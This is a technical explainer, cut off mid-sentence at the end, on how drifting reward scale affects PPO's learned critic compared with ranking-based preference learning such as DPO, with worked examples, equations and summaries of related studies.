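# Ranking-based preference learning and value-based reinforcement learning when the reward scale drifts during training

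## The claim and the concepts behind it

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over actions or, for a language model, over whole outputs. The return is the sum of rewards collected over one attempt. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from a given situation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 method that became a standard choice for fine-tuning language models on human feedback, usually trains a critic.

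In preference learning, the training data are pairs of outcomes for the same task, with the better one labeled. The policy learns to make the better outcome more likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, does this without a critic.

Some researchers hold that ranking-based preference learning is more stable than value-based reinforcement learning when the reward scale drifts. Reward scale drift is a change during training in the typical size of returns, or of the differences between them, and it can span several orders of magnitude in one run.

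### The claim

If only the scale of returns changes, comparisons between attempts stay the same, but a critic's targets move. Suppose every return in a task doubles partway through training. The better of two attempts is still the better one. The optimal policies are also the same, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not affect which policies are optimal, a fact that *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses when comparing theories of how people judge behaviour. But the returns the critic has to predict have doubled, so its predictions are half of what they should be until further training corrects them.

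Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, put this in a precise form. Their system trains a language model to choose experiments on a system whose causal graph is known and whose mechanisms are not. The reward for an experiment is mostly the amount by which it reduces the prediction error of a separate model, the learner. Early experiments teach the learner a great deal and late ones very little, so rewards shrink as the work succeeds. They assume that the reward for action $a$ at time $t$ splits into two factors:

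$$r_t(a) = f(t)\, g(a)$$

Here $f(t)$ is a positive scale that never increases, and $g(a)$ is the relative quality of the action, which stays roughly constant. The difference in reward between two actions is $f(t)\,(g(a_w) - g(a_l))$, which has the same sign at every $t$. The average reward, which a critic would have to predict in this one-step setting, is $f(t)$ times the average of $g$, so it changes with $f$. The DPO loss contains only probabilities from the policy and a fixed reference policy, so $f$ does not appear in it once the pairs are labeled.

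The ordering argument holds for any positive factor $f$, so it covers rewards that grow as well as rewards that shrink. It also requires the same factor to apply to all the actions being compared.

As evidence for the assumption, Cooper and Velasquez report that the average error reduction fell about 500-fold over training, while the rank correlation between the ordering of candidates in one episode and the next stayed above 0.85 (1 would be an identical order). This supports the assumption as an approximation, but the correlation compares only neighbouring episodes, so it could miss a slow reshuffling over the whole run. If a critic stopped learning early in such a run, its predictions would end up about 500 times too large. Real critics keep learning, and how far they lag depends partly on how fast the scale changes.

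### Return, critic, baseline and advantage

In symbols, the return is $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The value function of a policy $\pi$, in the definition of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the return to expect from state $s$ when $\pi$ chooses the actions:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,]$$

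A critic is a network that approximates this function. Its target depends on the policy as well as the rewards, so the target changes during training even when the reward function stays fixed.

In a small example, a task has two states, A and B, and each attempt consists of one action, good or bad. In state A, the good action returns 1.1 and the bad one returns 0.9. In state B, they return 11 and 9. If the policy picks each action half the time, the expected return is 1 in state A and 10 in state B, and the critic predicts exactly these values.

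The simplest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its return. Used raw, this is a noisy recipe. In state A both actions have positive returns, so both get a push upwards whenever the policy tries them, and the good one wins only because its pushes are slightly larger. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the return cleans this up:

$$(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

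The baseline can depend on the state without changing the average update, as long as it does not depend on the action. Action probabilities sum to one, so the baseline's contributions cancel. The critic's prediction is a natural baseline. With it, the good action in state A gets +0.1 and the bad one gets −0.1, while in state B they get +1 and −1.

Those differences are advantages, defined as $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, where $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. In practice the true advantage is unknown, so algorithms have to estimate it.

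### What PPO optimises

PPO is a policy gradient method with a limit on how much each update can gain by moving the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from a ratio, $\rho_t(\theta)$: the probability that the new policy gives to the action taken at time $t$, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. They then maximise

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

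where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage, the objective rewards making it more likely, up to 1.2 times its old probability. Beyond that point there is nothing more to gain. For a negative advantage the cut-off is 0.8. The minimum ensures that the clip removes only gains: if the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the full penalty still counts. The clip acts on the ratio, a pure number with no reward units in it. The advantage is where the size of the rewards comes in.

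The critic learns alongside, by a squared-error loss:

$$L^{\text{VF}}(\theta) = \left(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2$$

The target $V_t^{\text{targ}}$ comes from the returns of recent attempts. When the policy and the critic share parameters, PPO combines their losses into one objective. A coefficient sets the weight of the critic's loss, and the objective can include a bonus for keeping the policy varied.

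The critic's predictions then go back into the advantage. The one-step estimate is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The temporal-difference error $\delta$ is the reward just received, plus the predicted value of where the action led, minus the predicted value of where it started. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduces generalised advantage estimation, which takes an exponentially weighted average of this estimate and longer versions of it that count more steps of real reward before using the critic's prediction. In the two-state example, an attempt ends after one action, so there is no next state and $\delta$ is the return minus the critic's prediction.

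PPO's clipped objective contains an advantage estimate, which doesn't have to come from a critic. It usually does come from a learned value function, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes this as PPO's practice. A critic with outdated predictions distorts the update through this estimate, and the fuller account of PPO's critic covers why.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

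A preference pair consists of a preferred outcome, $y_w$, and a dispreferred outcome, $y_l$, for the same task $x$. The label can come from a person or from a program that already has numerical scores for both outcomes. If the program compares the scores and keeps only the result, it produces a hard label, which records only which outcome scored higher. Cooper and Velasquez generate their labels this way. At each step, the policy proposes four experiments and the system tries each on a copy of the learner. The system then pairs the highest-scoring proposal with the lowest-scoring one and discards the scores.

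Human judgements are less consistent than a program's, and the usual way to describe them is the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two outcomes and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference in rewards matters here, and its size matters a lot. If the returns in the two-state example served as Bradley-Terry rewards, a judge would prefer the good action about 55% of the time in state A, where the gap is 0.2, and about 88% of the time in state B, where it is 2. A hard label would favour the good action every time in both. So "learning from preferences" covers two procedures that treat reward sizes quite differently,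 and the claim about scale, in the form that Cooper and Velasquez prove, is about the hard-label one.

DPO trains the policy on such pairs with a classification loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model before preference training. The terms $h_w$ and $h_l$ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the policy makes the preferred and dispreferred outputs, respectively, than the reference does. The loss falls as $h_w$ increases relative to $h_l$. Rafailov and colleagues set out to maximise reward with a penalty for straying from the reference, and a larger $\beta$ means a heavier penalty. The loss does not take a reward or a value estimate as input. Rewards can affect it only through which pairs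 are in the data and which output in each pair is labelled as preferred.

### Why PPO counts as value-based here

Cooper and Velasquez call PPO "value-based", which departs from the standard textbook classification. There, a value-based method, such as Q-learning, learns the values of actions and picks the action with the highest one; it has no separate policy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* therefore lists PPO under policy-based methods. It also uses the common name "actor-critic" for methods that combine a policy (the actor) with learned values. Usage varies, though. Poupart (2025), in the university lecture *Lecture 4b*, labels actor-critic a "policy and value-based method".

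Here, "value-based" has the broader sense of any method that relies on a learned value function, including PPO, because that sense is useful for questions of scale. However, it groups together methods that use the function differently. Q-learning uses its value estimates to choose actions, whereas PPO's critic affects behaviour only through the updates, so its wrong predictions harm behaviour more slowly and less directly.

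### Three kinds of drift

Returns can grow because the policy improves. A program that learns to survive longer in a video game collects more points per attempt, even though the scoring rules stay the same. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) developed a way to normalise a value network's targets, partly because the size of the values to be predicted changes as the behaviour does. This growth seldom multiplies every action's return by the same factor, because the increase comes from better play afterwards, and some actions leave more room for better play than others.

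Differences in return between attempts can shrink as the policy nears the optimum. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. When the success rate rises from 50% to 99%, the average return almost doubles, but the standard deviation of the returns falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. Using a single word like "scale" for both the average and the spread obscures this difference. In ACE, the two fall together because the learner has less and less left to gain from any experiment, good or bad.

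The reward function itself can change. An engineer may rescale it, or the training procedure may keep refitting it. The second is common where the reward is a network trained on human judgements. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that such a reward may be non-stationary and for that reason favours policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs. There is also little to hold the scale of a learned reward in place. Pairwise preferences carry the relative order of rewards and no information about their scale, as *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) points out, so a reward model refitted on new comparisons can come out with a different spread. (Bradley-Terry probabilities do depend on the size of the gap, so noisy repeated judgements contain some information about it. Single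 clean labels do not.)

If all returns in the two-state example rise a hundredfold, the good action returns 110 and the bad one 90 in state A, and 1,100 and 900 in state B. At first the critic still predicts 1 and 10, although the correct values are now 100 and 1,000. The claim holds most clearly in this case, the simplest change to the reward function, where every reward is multiplied by the same positive factor. The other two kinds of drift match this case only in part.

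### Dropping the critic and dropping reward sizes

The claim combines two ideas, training without a critic and training without using the size of rewards. DPO on hard labels does both, which makes them easy to confuse, but a method can do either one alone.

The P3O algorithm in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has no critic but still uses the size of rewards. It samples two responses to the same prompt and weights the update by the difference between their rewards, so the second response replaces the critic's prediction used in PPO. If all rewards rise a hundredfold, so does that difference. By contrast, DQN, an earlier Q-learning system that learned to play a range of Atari games, relied on a learned value function but discarded most information about reward size by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that eating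 a single ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* can be worth up to 1,600 points, which DQN counted as 1.

Evidence for one idea is therefore not evidence for the other. If P3O trains more steadily than PPO, that may support removing critics, but it does not show that rankings are better than numerical rewards, since P3O uses the numbers. Similarly, good results with clipped rewards are not evidence against critics. Cooper and Velasquez compare ACE with PPO on the same reward signal and attribute PPO's weaker result to its value estimates failing as rewards shrink. They may be right, but ACE removes both the critic and the reward sizes, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

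## What a changing return scale does to PPO's critic

When the scale of returns changes, the critic's gradients, which set how far each training step moves the network, change size. Its predictions also stay at the old scale until training corrects them. Either problem can affect the policy, although PPO and the optimisers people use with it limit the damage.

### Gradient size

Critics usually end in a linear layer. The lower layers turn a state $s$ into a list of features $h_\theta(s)$, and the last layer weights and adds them:

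$$V(s) = w^\top h_\theta(s) + b$$

Training reduces the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$, where $e = V(s) - G$ is the prediction minus the return. By the chain rule, the gradients are

$$\nabla_w = e\,h_\theta(s), \qquad \nabla_\theta = e\,J_\theta(s)^\top w$$

where $J_\theta(s)$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the lower-layer parameters.

If every return is multiplied by $c$ and the critic has adapted by multiplying $w$ and $b$ by $c$, returns scatter $c$ times as widely around the predictions, so $e$ is $c$ times larger. The last layer's gradient contains $e$ once and grows by a factor of $c$. The lower layers' gradient contains both $e$ and $w$, so it grows by $c^2$. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers. They consider the linear growth acceptable, since the last layer's weights have to grow with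 the targets anyway. The lower layers don't need larger updates, because the same features still work. Very large steps there can move the network to parameters where its errors are high.

In the two-state example, a hundredfold rise in returns disrupts training more than this comparison suggests, because the critic does not adapt at once. In state A its errors had been about 0.1. Right after the jump it still predicts 1, but the returns are 110 and 90, so its errors and the gradients in every layer are about a thousand times larger. Halfway through the correction, the errors are still 500 times their old size and $w$ is 50 times larger, so the lower-layer gradients are about 25,000 times larger, before settling at 10,000 times their old size.

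With plain gradient descent, a learning rate that suited the old returns could now be far too high. If returns fall a hundredfold instead, the lower layers get gradients 10,000 times smaller and almost stop learning.

### Outdated predictions

While the critic catches up, PPO computes advantages from its old predictions. Implementations commonly normalise these advantages over a batch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, the PPO program in an open-source library, does so by default. Suppose a large batch contains each action in each state equally often, just after the hundredfold rise:

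| | A, good | A, bad | B, good | B, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 110 | 90 | 1,100 | 900 |
| Raw advantage, correct critic | +10 | −10 | +100 | −100 |
| Normalised, correct critic | +0.14 | −0.14 | +1.41 | −1.41 |
| Raw advantage, outdated critic | +109 | +89 | +1,090 | +890 |
| Normalised, outdated critic | −0.97 | −1.01 | +1.21 | +0.77 |

With the outdated critic, taking the good action in state A makes it less likely, and taking the bad action in state B makes it more likely, because the update depends mostly on which state the policy was in.

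If state A were the only state, batch normalisation would have cancelled the effect of the critic's lag. The raw advantages 109 and 89 have a mean of 99 and a standard deviation of 10, so they become +1 and −1, exactly what a correct critic would give. But normalisation only removes error that is the same in every state, and a change of scale produces errors proportional to each state's value.

On average, the wrong signs do less harm than they appear to. In A, the update pushes both actions down but pushes the bad one slightly harder, so the good action still gains on average, as it would with any baseline that depends only on the state. But a finite batch can depart from this average. If the policy tries the good action five times in A and the bad one three times, the five downward pushes on the good action outweigh the three on the bad one, and the good action becomes less likely. With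 a correct critic, all eight attempts would have favoured the good action. The batch would need about 2,000 attempts in A, and about 20 in B, for the average signal to equal one standard deviation of this sampling noise.

A fall in returns is much worse by this measure. Suppose returns drop to a hundredth of their original values, so that state A returns 0.011 or 0.009 while the critic still predicts 1. After normalisation, both actions in A have advantages of about +1 and both actions in B about −1. The advantages of the good and bad actions differ by only 0.0004 in A and 0.0045 in B. The same calculation gives about 20 million attempts in A and 200,000 in B. The critic's error is smaller in absolute terms than after the rise, but far larger relative to the differences the policy has to learn from. ACE's rewards also fell, but gradually, which is easier for a critic to track than a sudden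 drop.

So far each attempt has lasted one step. In longer tasks there is also a systematic bias, because PPO uses the critic's predictions for later states as well. Generalised advantage estimation has a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that controls how much. If $\varepsilon(s)$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates state $s$, the average error in the advantage is

$$-\varepsilon(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{j \ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^j\,\varepsilon(s_{t+1+j})$$

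The first term cancels on average because it depends only on the current state, but the sum may not cancel because it depends on which states follow the action.

Suppose a policy can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after twenty steps, and the critic correctly values every state on the way to the later reward at 2. Then all rewards rise a hundredfold. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, PPO estimates a return of 100 for the immediate option and about 73 for the delayed one, whose true return is 200. The estimates combine observed rewards at the new scale with predicted rewards at the old scale, which biases the policy toward earlier rewards. After a fall in scale the bias reverses, and PPO overestimates options with later rewards.

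*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the critic's learning as a tracking problem, in which the target moves whenever the policy does. Its error bound includes the critic's tracking error multiplied by a coefficient that is zero when $\lambda = 1$ or when a task lasts one step. The bound is also smaller when the critic learns quickly relative to the policy. The theorem assumes a fixed reward function and unnormalised advantages, so it covers a scale that drifts because the policy improves, but not one that changes because an engineer alters the rewards. Altering the rewards moves the critic's target even if the policy does not change, so slowing the policy's updates would not prevent it.

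Recent training of large language models often avoids this bias. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) and *T1* (2026), which trains models to work in a computer terminal, both set $\gamma = \lambda = 1$. The advantage is then the actual return minus a single critic prediction, so an outdated critic adds noise but no bias.

### Loss weights, shared layers and clipping

The weight on the critic's loss is one of several fixed numbers in PPO programs that suit one reward scale and not another. Stable-Baselines3 adds the policy loss to 0.5 times the critic's squared error and trains on the total. Normalised advantages have the same typical size whatever the rewards, so the policy loss keeps roughly its old size. But once the critic has adapted to returns a hundred times larger, its squared error is 10,000 times larger. If the policy and the critic share layers, the critic's gradient then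 dominates those layers. The documentation for Ray, a computing framework that includes a PPO implementation, says that users must tune the weight if they share layers, but a tuned weight can become wrong as the reward scale drifts during the run.

Separate policy and critic networks do not fully solve this, because gradient clipping still lets a large critic gradient shrink the policy's gradient. Stable-Baselines3 measures the length of the whole gradient, policy and critic together, and scales it down to 0.5 if it is longer. Suppose the policy's part has length 0.4 and the critic's part jumps to 50. Clipping then divides both by about 100, which reduces the policy's part to about 0.004.

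Value clipping can prolong the lag because it limits how far the critic's predictions may move. Stable-Baselines3 leaves value clipping off by default, and its code includes a warning that the limit depends on reward scaling. EasyPPO and T1 both use a limit of 0.2, which may be reasonable for rewards near 1. In the two-state example, a critic whose predictions could move by 0.2 per batch would need about 500 batches to get from 1 to 100 in state A, and about 5,000 to get from 10 to 1,000 in state B.

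Ray's similarly named setting, which defaults to 10, works differently. A reply to the forum user Benedikt_Schesch in *Ray RLLIB PPO does not solve very simple problem* explains that the setting caps the critic's loss, and suggests that 10 is too low for that user's rewards. Above the cap, the loss has no gradient, so a prediction that is off by more than about 3.2 gets no correction. After the hundredfold rise in the two-state example, every prediction would be off by more than that and would stay uncorrected.

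### What Adam absorbs

The figures of 10,000 and 25,000 describe gradients, and the size of the resulting updates depends on the optimiser. Deep reinforcement learning commonly uses Adam, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient is $c$ times larger, the numerator and denominator are both $c$ times larger, so the update stays the same size. A constant reward scale therefore has little effect on the critic's update size under Adam.

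A sudden change is different, because the average of squares has a longer memory. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, work out what happens when a steady gradient becomes $k$ times larger. At the $n$th update after the change, the update's size, relative to the normal size of 1, is

$$\frac{\beta_1^{n} + k(1-\beta_1^{n})}{\sqrt{\beta_2^{n} + k^2(1-\beta_2^{n})}}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the two averages forget. With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999 and a large $k$, the first update is about 3.2 times the normal size. The formula peaks at about 6.6 around the twelfth update and is still near 1.3 after a thousand. A sixfold overshoot can do harm, but it is a long way from 10,000.

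There is some evidence that the overshoot matters. Ellis and colleagues found that gradients grow significantly in real runs when the training objective changes. When they reset Adam's step counter at each change, which shrinks the first updates afterward, DQN's score on a ten-game Atari benchmark rose from 28.8% to 65.7% of human level, and PPO also improved on Craftax, a survival game. The objective changed in these tests because the algorithms kept replacing their data or targets, not because anyone rescaled the rewards, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward drift.

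*The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) describes the same delay and mentions reports that bringing the two memory lengths closer can help. In the Craftax tests, however, making the lengths equal gave PPO no significant improvement over Adam's defaults.

Adam recovers more slowly from a fall in gradient size. After a hundredfold fall, the same formula gives updates of about 1% of normal size at step 100 and about 12% at step 5,000. In the gradient clipping example, a jump in the critic's gradient cut the policy's gradient about a hundredfold. If that cut persisted, Adam would take thousands of steps to restore the policy's updates to full size.

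Adam's control over step size mostly replaces the risk of an explosion with a longer lag in the critic's predictions. Plain gradient descent makes larger corrections for larger errors, but Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per update, however wrong the prediction is. If a last-layer weight has to grow from 0.1 to 10 at a learning rate of 0.0003, it needs about 33,000 updates, or about 100 rollouts with the default settings in Stable-Baselines3. A real critic might adapt sooner because the lower layers can account for part of the change.

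It also cannot rebalance examples within a batch, because it receives only their combined gradient. Molinghen, Delecluse and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search*, met this problem when they trained PPO and a Q-learning method, DDQN, to guide searches for good delivery routes and production schedules. Repairing a broken constraint could earn orders of magnitude more reward than shortening a valid route. They argue that the large rewards dominate the gradients, so the networks learn to estimate either large values or small ones accurately, but not both. For two of their three problems, they used the logarithm of the improvement as one of the rewards. PPO's results varied less between reward functions than DDQN's did, which they attribute to PPO's critic not directly choosing actions.

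### Fresh data and old rewards

PPO trains on recent attempts and then throws them away. This is useful in preference-based reinforcement learning, where the reward model keeps changing as it learns from new comparisons.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains that early work used on-policy algorithms, which learn from their current behaviour, to reduce the effect of changing rewards, and it rebuilds that approach with PPO. The main alternative, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), needs less data because it learns from a large store of past experience. But that store keeps rewards from earlier versions of the reward model, so SAC trains on a mixture of old and new rewards and can become unstable.

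PEBBLE, a method built on SAC, has a simple way round this: it recalculates the reward of every stored experience whenever the reward model changes. Lee and colleagues compared it with their PPO version on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each and simulated human judges. They tuned each method separately for each task and gave both the same pre-training. PEBBLE did better in most cases, especially with the robot arms. So fresh data helps PPO when rewards change, but a method that updates the rewards in its old data can get the same benefit and learn more from each attempt.

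Even after PPO discards old data, its critic's weights still reflect the old rewards, because the critic keeps what it learned from earlier batches. When the next batch has rewards at a new scale, the critic has to unlearn the old scale.

### Experiments that rescale rewards

*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) tested how much PPO depends on reward scale in simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of a million steps per task. Multiplying the rewards by a suitable constant more than doubled the average reward on Humanoid, Walker and Hopper. This worked as well as a more complicated scheme that divides rewards by the standard deviation of cumulative returns.

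Their explanation is that PPO works better when rewards match the size of a new critic's predictions. In the first 100 steps, unscaled rewards gave uneven distributions of advantages on these three tasks, and scaling smoothed them. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, and they left open whether a better starting point for the critic would have the same effect. Their critic also had a learning rate of 0.00002, fifteen times lower than the policy's. With an optimiser such as Adam, a critic with such a low learning rate would take a long time to reach large targets, which may have made the reward scale matter more than it otherwise would.

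In Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, scaling does much less for PPO. They trained PPO and DDQN to control a genetic algorithm, a search method that improves a population of candidate solutions by mutation and recombination. At each step the policy chose the population size. The genetic algorithm had to solve OneMax, a simple problem in which it must find a hidden string of $n$ bits. The reward was the improvement in the solution minus the number of candidates evaluated, which can become very negative when $n$ is large. The scaled version divided this reward by $n$. Each setting had ten runs of 500,000 steps. The table gives the number of evaluations used by the best policy found, divided by $n$, so lower is better:

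| | $n=50$ | $n=100$ | $n=200$ | $n=300$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, original reward | 5.53 | 6.67 | 7.81 | 8.53 |
| PPO, scaled reward | 5.53 | 6.40 | 7.41 | 8.04 |
| DDQN, original reward | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| DDQN, scaled reward | 5.11 | 5.84 | 6.82 | 6.17 |
| Policy derived from theory | 5.48 | 5.93 | 6.24 | 6.30 |

Scaling reduced PPO's evaluations by at most 6%, compared with 28% for DDQN on the largest problem. Dividing by the standard deviation of cumulative rewards also brought no noticeable improvement. Nguyen and colleagues blame PPO's poor results mainly on too little exploration. With the original reward, PPO settled early on a bad policy, and with the scaled reward, its policy kept changing without converging. They normalised PPO's advantages throughout, which already removed the effect of reward size on the policy's update. That may be why further scaling did so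 little.

These studies suggest that a poorly chosen reward scale can severely impair PPO in some set-ups and barely matter in others. But both used a constant factor for the whole run, so they did not test how the critic lags after the scale changes. A direct test would multiply the rewards by a constant partway through a run and track the critic's error afterwards.

### Critic error in recent training runs

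Returns change scale in ordinary training. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) compared the first 10 million frames of a billion-frame training run with the last 200 million on 57 Atari games. Scores and reward frequencies changed substantially, and the critic's loss could rise or fall greatly within one game. Across games, the loss differed by up to ten orders of magnitude. The agent used a form of Q-learning, but a PPO critic would be trained on the same games and growing scores.

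A common way to follow a critic's accuracy is explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V)}{\text{Var}(G)}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that always predicts the same number. In the two-state example, it starts at 0.98. It drops to 0.02 right after a hundredfold rise in the return scale, or to about −9,600 right after a hundredfold fall. An error that is the same in every state doesn't affect explained variance, and normalising the advantages removes that kind of error.

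Some critics remain accurate as the policy improves. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains two language models to use tools and measures the critics' explained variance on separate test attempts every 50 steps. Explained variance rose steadily, passing 0.60 around step 100 for the larger model and step 150 for the smaller one, and ended at 0.79 and 0.76, respectively. These critics had a warm-up period before PPO began.

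The runs in Zhou and colleagues were less orderly. On programming problems with graded scores, explained variance swung sharply in the PPO variants they used for comparison. One of those critics came close to a perfect score only after its policy had collapsed, so an accurate critic is no guarantee of a good policy. They attribute much of the instability to differences in noise between problems. For a single prompt $s$, the average squared length of the last layer's gradient is

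$$\|h(s)\|^2\left[(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[G \mid s])^2 + \text{Var}(G \mid s)\right]$$

The second term remains even when the prediction is exactly right. In the two-state example after the rise, the variance is still 100 in state A and 10,000 in state B once the critic is fully corrected. If the features have similar lengths, B contributes a hundred times as much as A to the average squared gradient.

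EasyPPO checked this on 512 responses to 16 prompts at each of training steps 30, 60 and 90. Prompts with more variable returns tended to produce larger critic gradients, and the pattern grew stronger later in training, as the formula predicts for a critic whose predictions are improving. The method therefore gives noisy prompts less weight in the critic's loss. The measurement shows that large returns can dominate a critic's training even after its predictions have caught up. Because it compares prompts at the same training step, it does not show a critic falling behind a moving scale.

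## Which changes of reward leave a ranking intact

Multiplying both scores in a pair by the same positive number leaves a hard label unchanged, as in ACE, and so does adding the same number to both. Suppose two outcomes have underlying scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and at time $t$ a program reports each one as $a(t)\,r + b(t)$, where $a(t)$ is positive. The difference between the reported scores is

$$\big(a(t)\,r_1 + b(t)\big) - \big(a(t)\,r_2 + b(t)\big) = a(t)\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

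The offset $b(t)$ cancels in the difference between the two rewards, and multiplying that difference by a positive number cannot change its sign. So if the first outcome ranks above the second at one time, it does so at every time, and tied outcomes stay tied.

*Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Pan, Lin et al., 2025) uses this property to train networks on routing and scheduling problems. As a network improves, its solutions to a given problem become almost equally good. The advantages in REINFORCE then shrink towards zero and learning slows, but two routes can still be ranked by length even when the difference is small.

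The factor and the offset can also differ between tasks, because both members of a pair come from the same task. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Rewarding DINO*, where they train one network to score camera images from 24 simulated robot tasks. They compare images only within a task, so each task can keep its own reward units. They leave out pairs with equal rewards, because neither image is preferred.

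Some changes of reward leave hard labels intact but alter the optimal policy under some numerical objectives. Pan and colleagues prove that in reinforcement learning with a bonus for keeping the policy varied, adding any function of the task to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Multiplying the reward does change it. The optimal policy gives each solution a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. With $\alpha = 1$, a solution that scores 1 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely. If all rewards double, it becomes 7.4 times as likely, although every hard label stays the same.

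### Increasing transformations of the return

Hard labels also stay the same when a strictly increasing function $m$ is applied to the returns, even if $m$ is not affine, because $m(G_1) > m(G_2)$ exactly when $G_1 > G_2$. Taking the logarithm or square root of positive returns therefore changes no labels. Capping returns at 10 can change them because the cap is not strictly increasing. It still ranks 11 above 9, but it makes 110 and 90 tie.

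*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model for choosing among responses only has to be right up to a monotone transformation. If an algorithm also uses the sizes of the scores, fewer transformations leave its behavior unchanged. *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (Glasmachers and Krause, 2020) contrasts two search algorithms on this point. CMA-ES behaves identically under every strictly increasing transformation, while HE-ES, which estimates curvature from the scores, does so only under positive affine ones.

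Transforming rewards can strongly affect training on their values even when it changes no labels. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses that beat a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. With a standard penalty for straying from the original model, training on the raw Bradley-Terry rewards multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by about 10. Subtracting the reference response's reward and taking the logarithm of the sigmoid before training still gives the better response the higher reward, but reduces the factor to about 1.01.

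A transformation that preserves the order of single returns can still reverse the order of averages. Suppose one plan always returns 4, while another returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 5 against 4. If we take the square root of each return, the first plan averages 2 and the second about 1.58, so the order reverses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that only positive affine transformations of the return preserve every comparison between averages. A program that labels plans by their average return over several attempts therefore has to apply any transformation to the average, not to each return.

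### Scores from different times

The proof uses the same $a(t)$ and $b(t)$ for both outcomes. If these differ, the ranking can reverse. Suppose an old outcome scored 5 when the scale was 1, and a new one scores 50 now that the scale is 100. On a common scale the old outcome is worth 5 and the new one 0.5, but the raw scores rank the new one higher. A change in the offset can also reverse the ranking, even if the scale stays the same.

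One remedy is to compare only outcomes scored at the same time, as ACE does. A label made this way stays valid if the scale later changes, so a program can safely store it. The program can safely reuse old scores only after recalculating them.

*PEBBLE* (2021) tests how much recalculating stored rewards helps the method it introduces. Recalculation significantly improved performance on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, with 1,400 preference queries. But it corrects any change in the learned reward, including changes in ranking, so the result does not show how much of the harm came from changes in scale alone.

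### Changes within one attempt

If the scale moves during an attempt, different steps get different factors, and the factor no longer comes outside the sum. An attempt with rewards (3, 0) beats one with rewards (0, 2), by 3 to 2. If the second step's rewards are ten times larger, it loses by 3 to 20. More generally, with a factor $a_k$ at step $k$, the difference between the returns is

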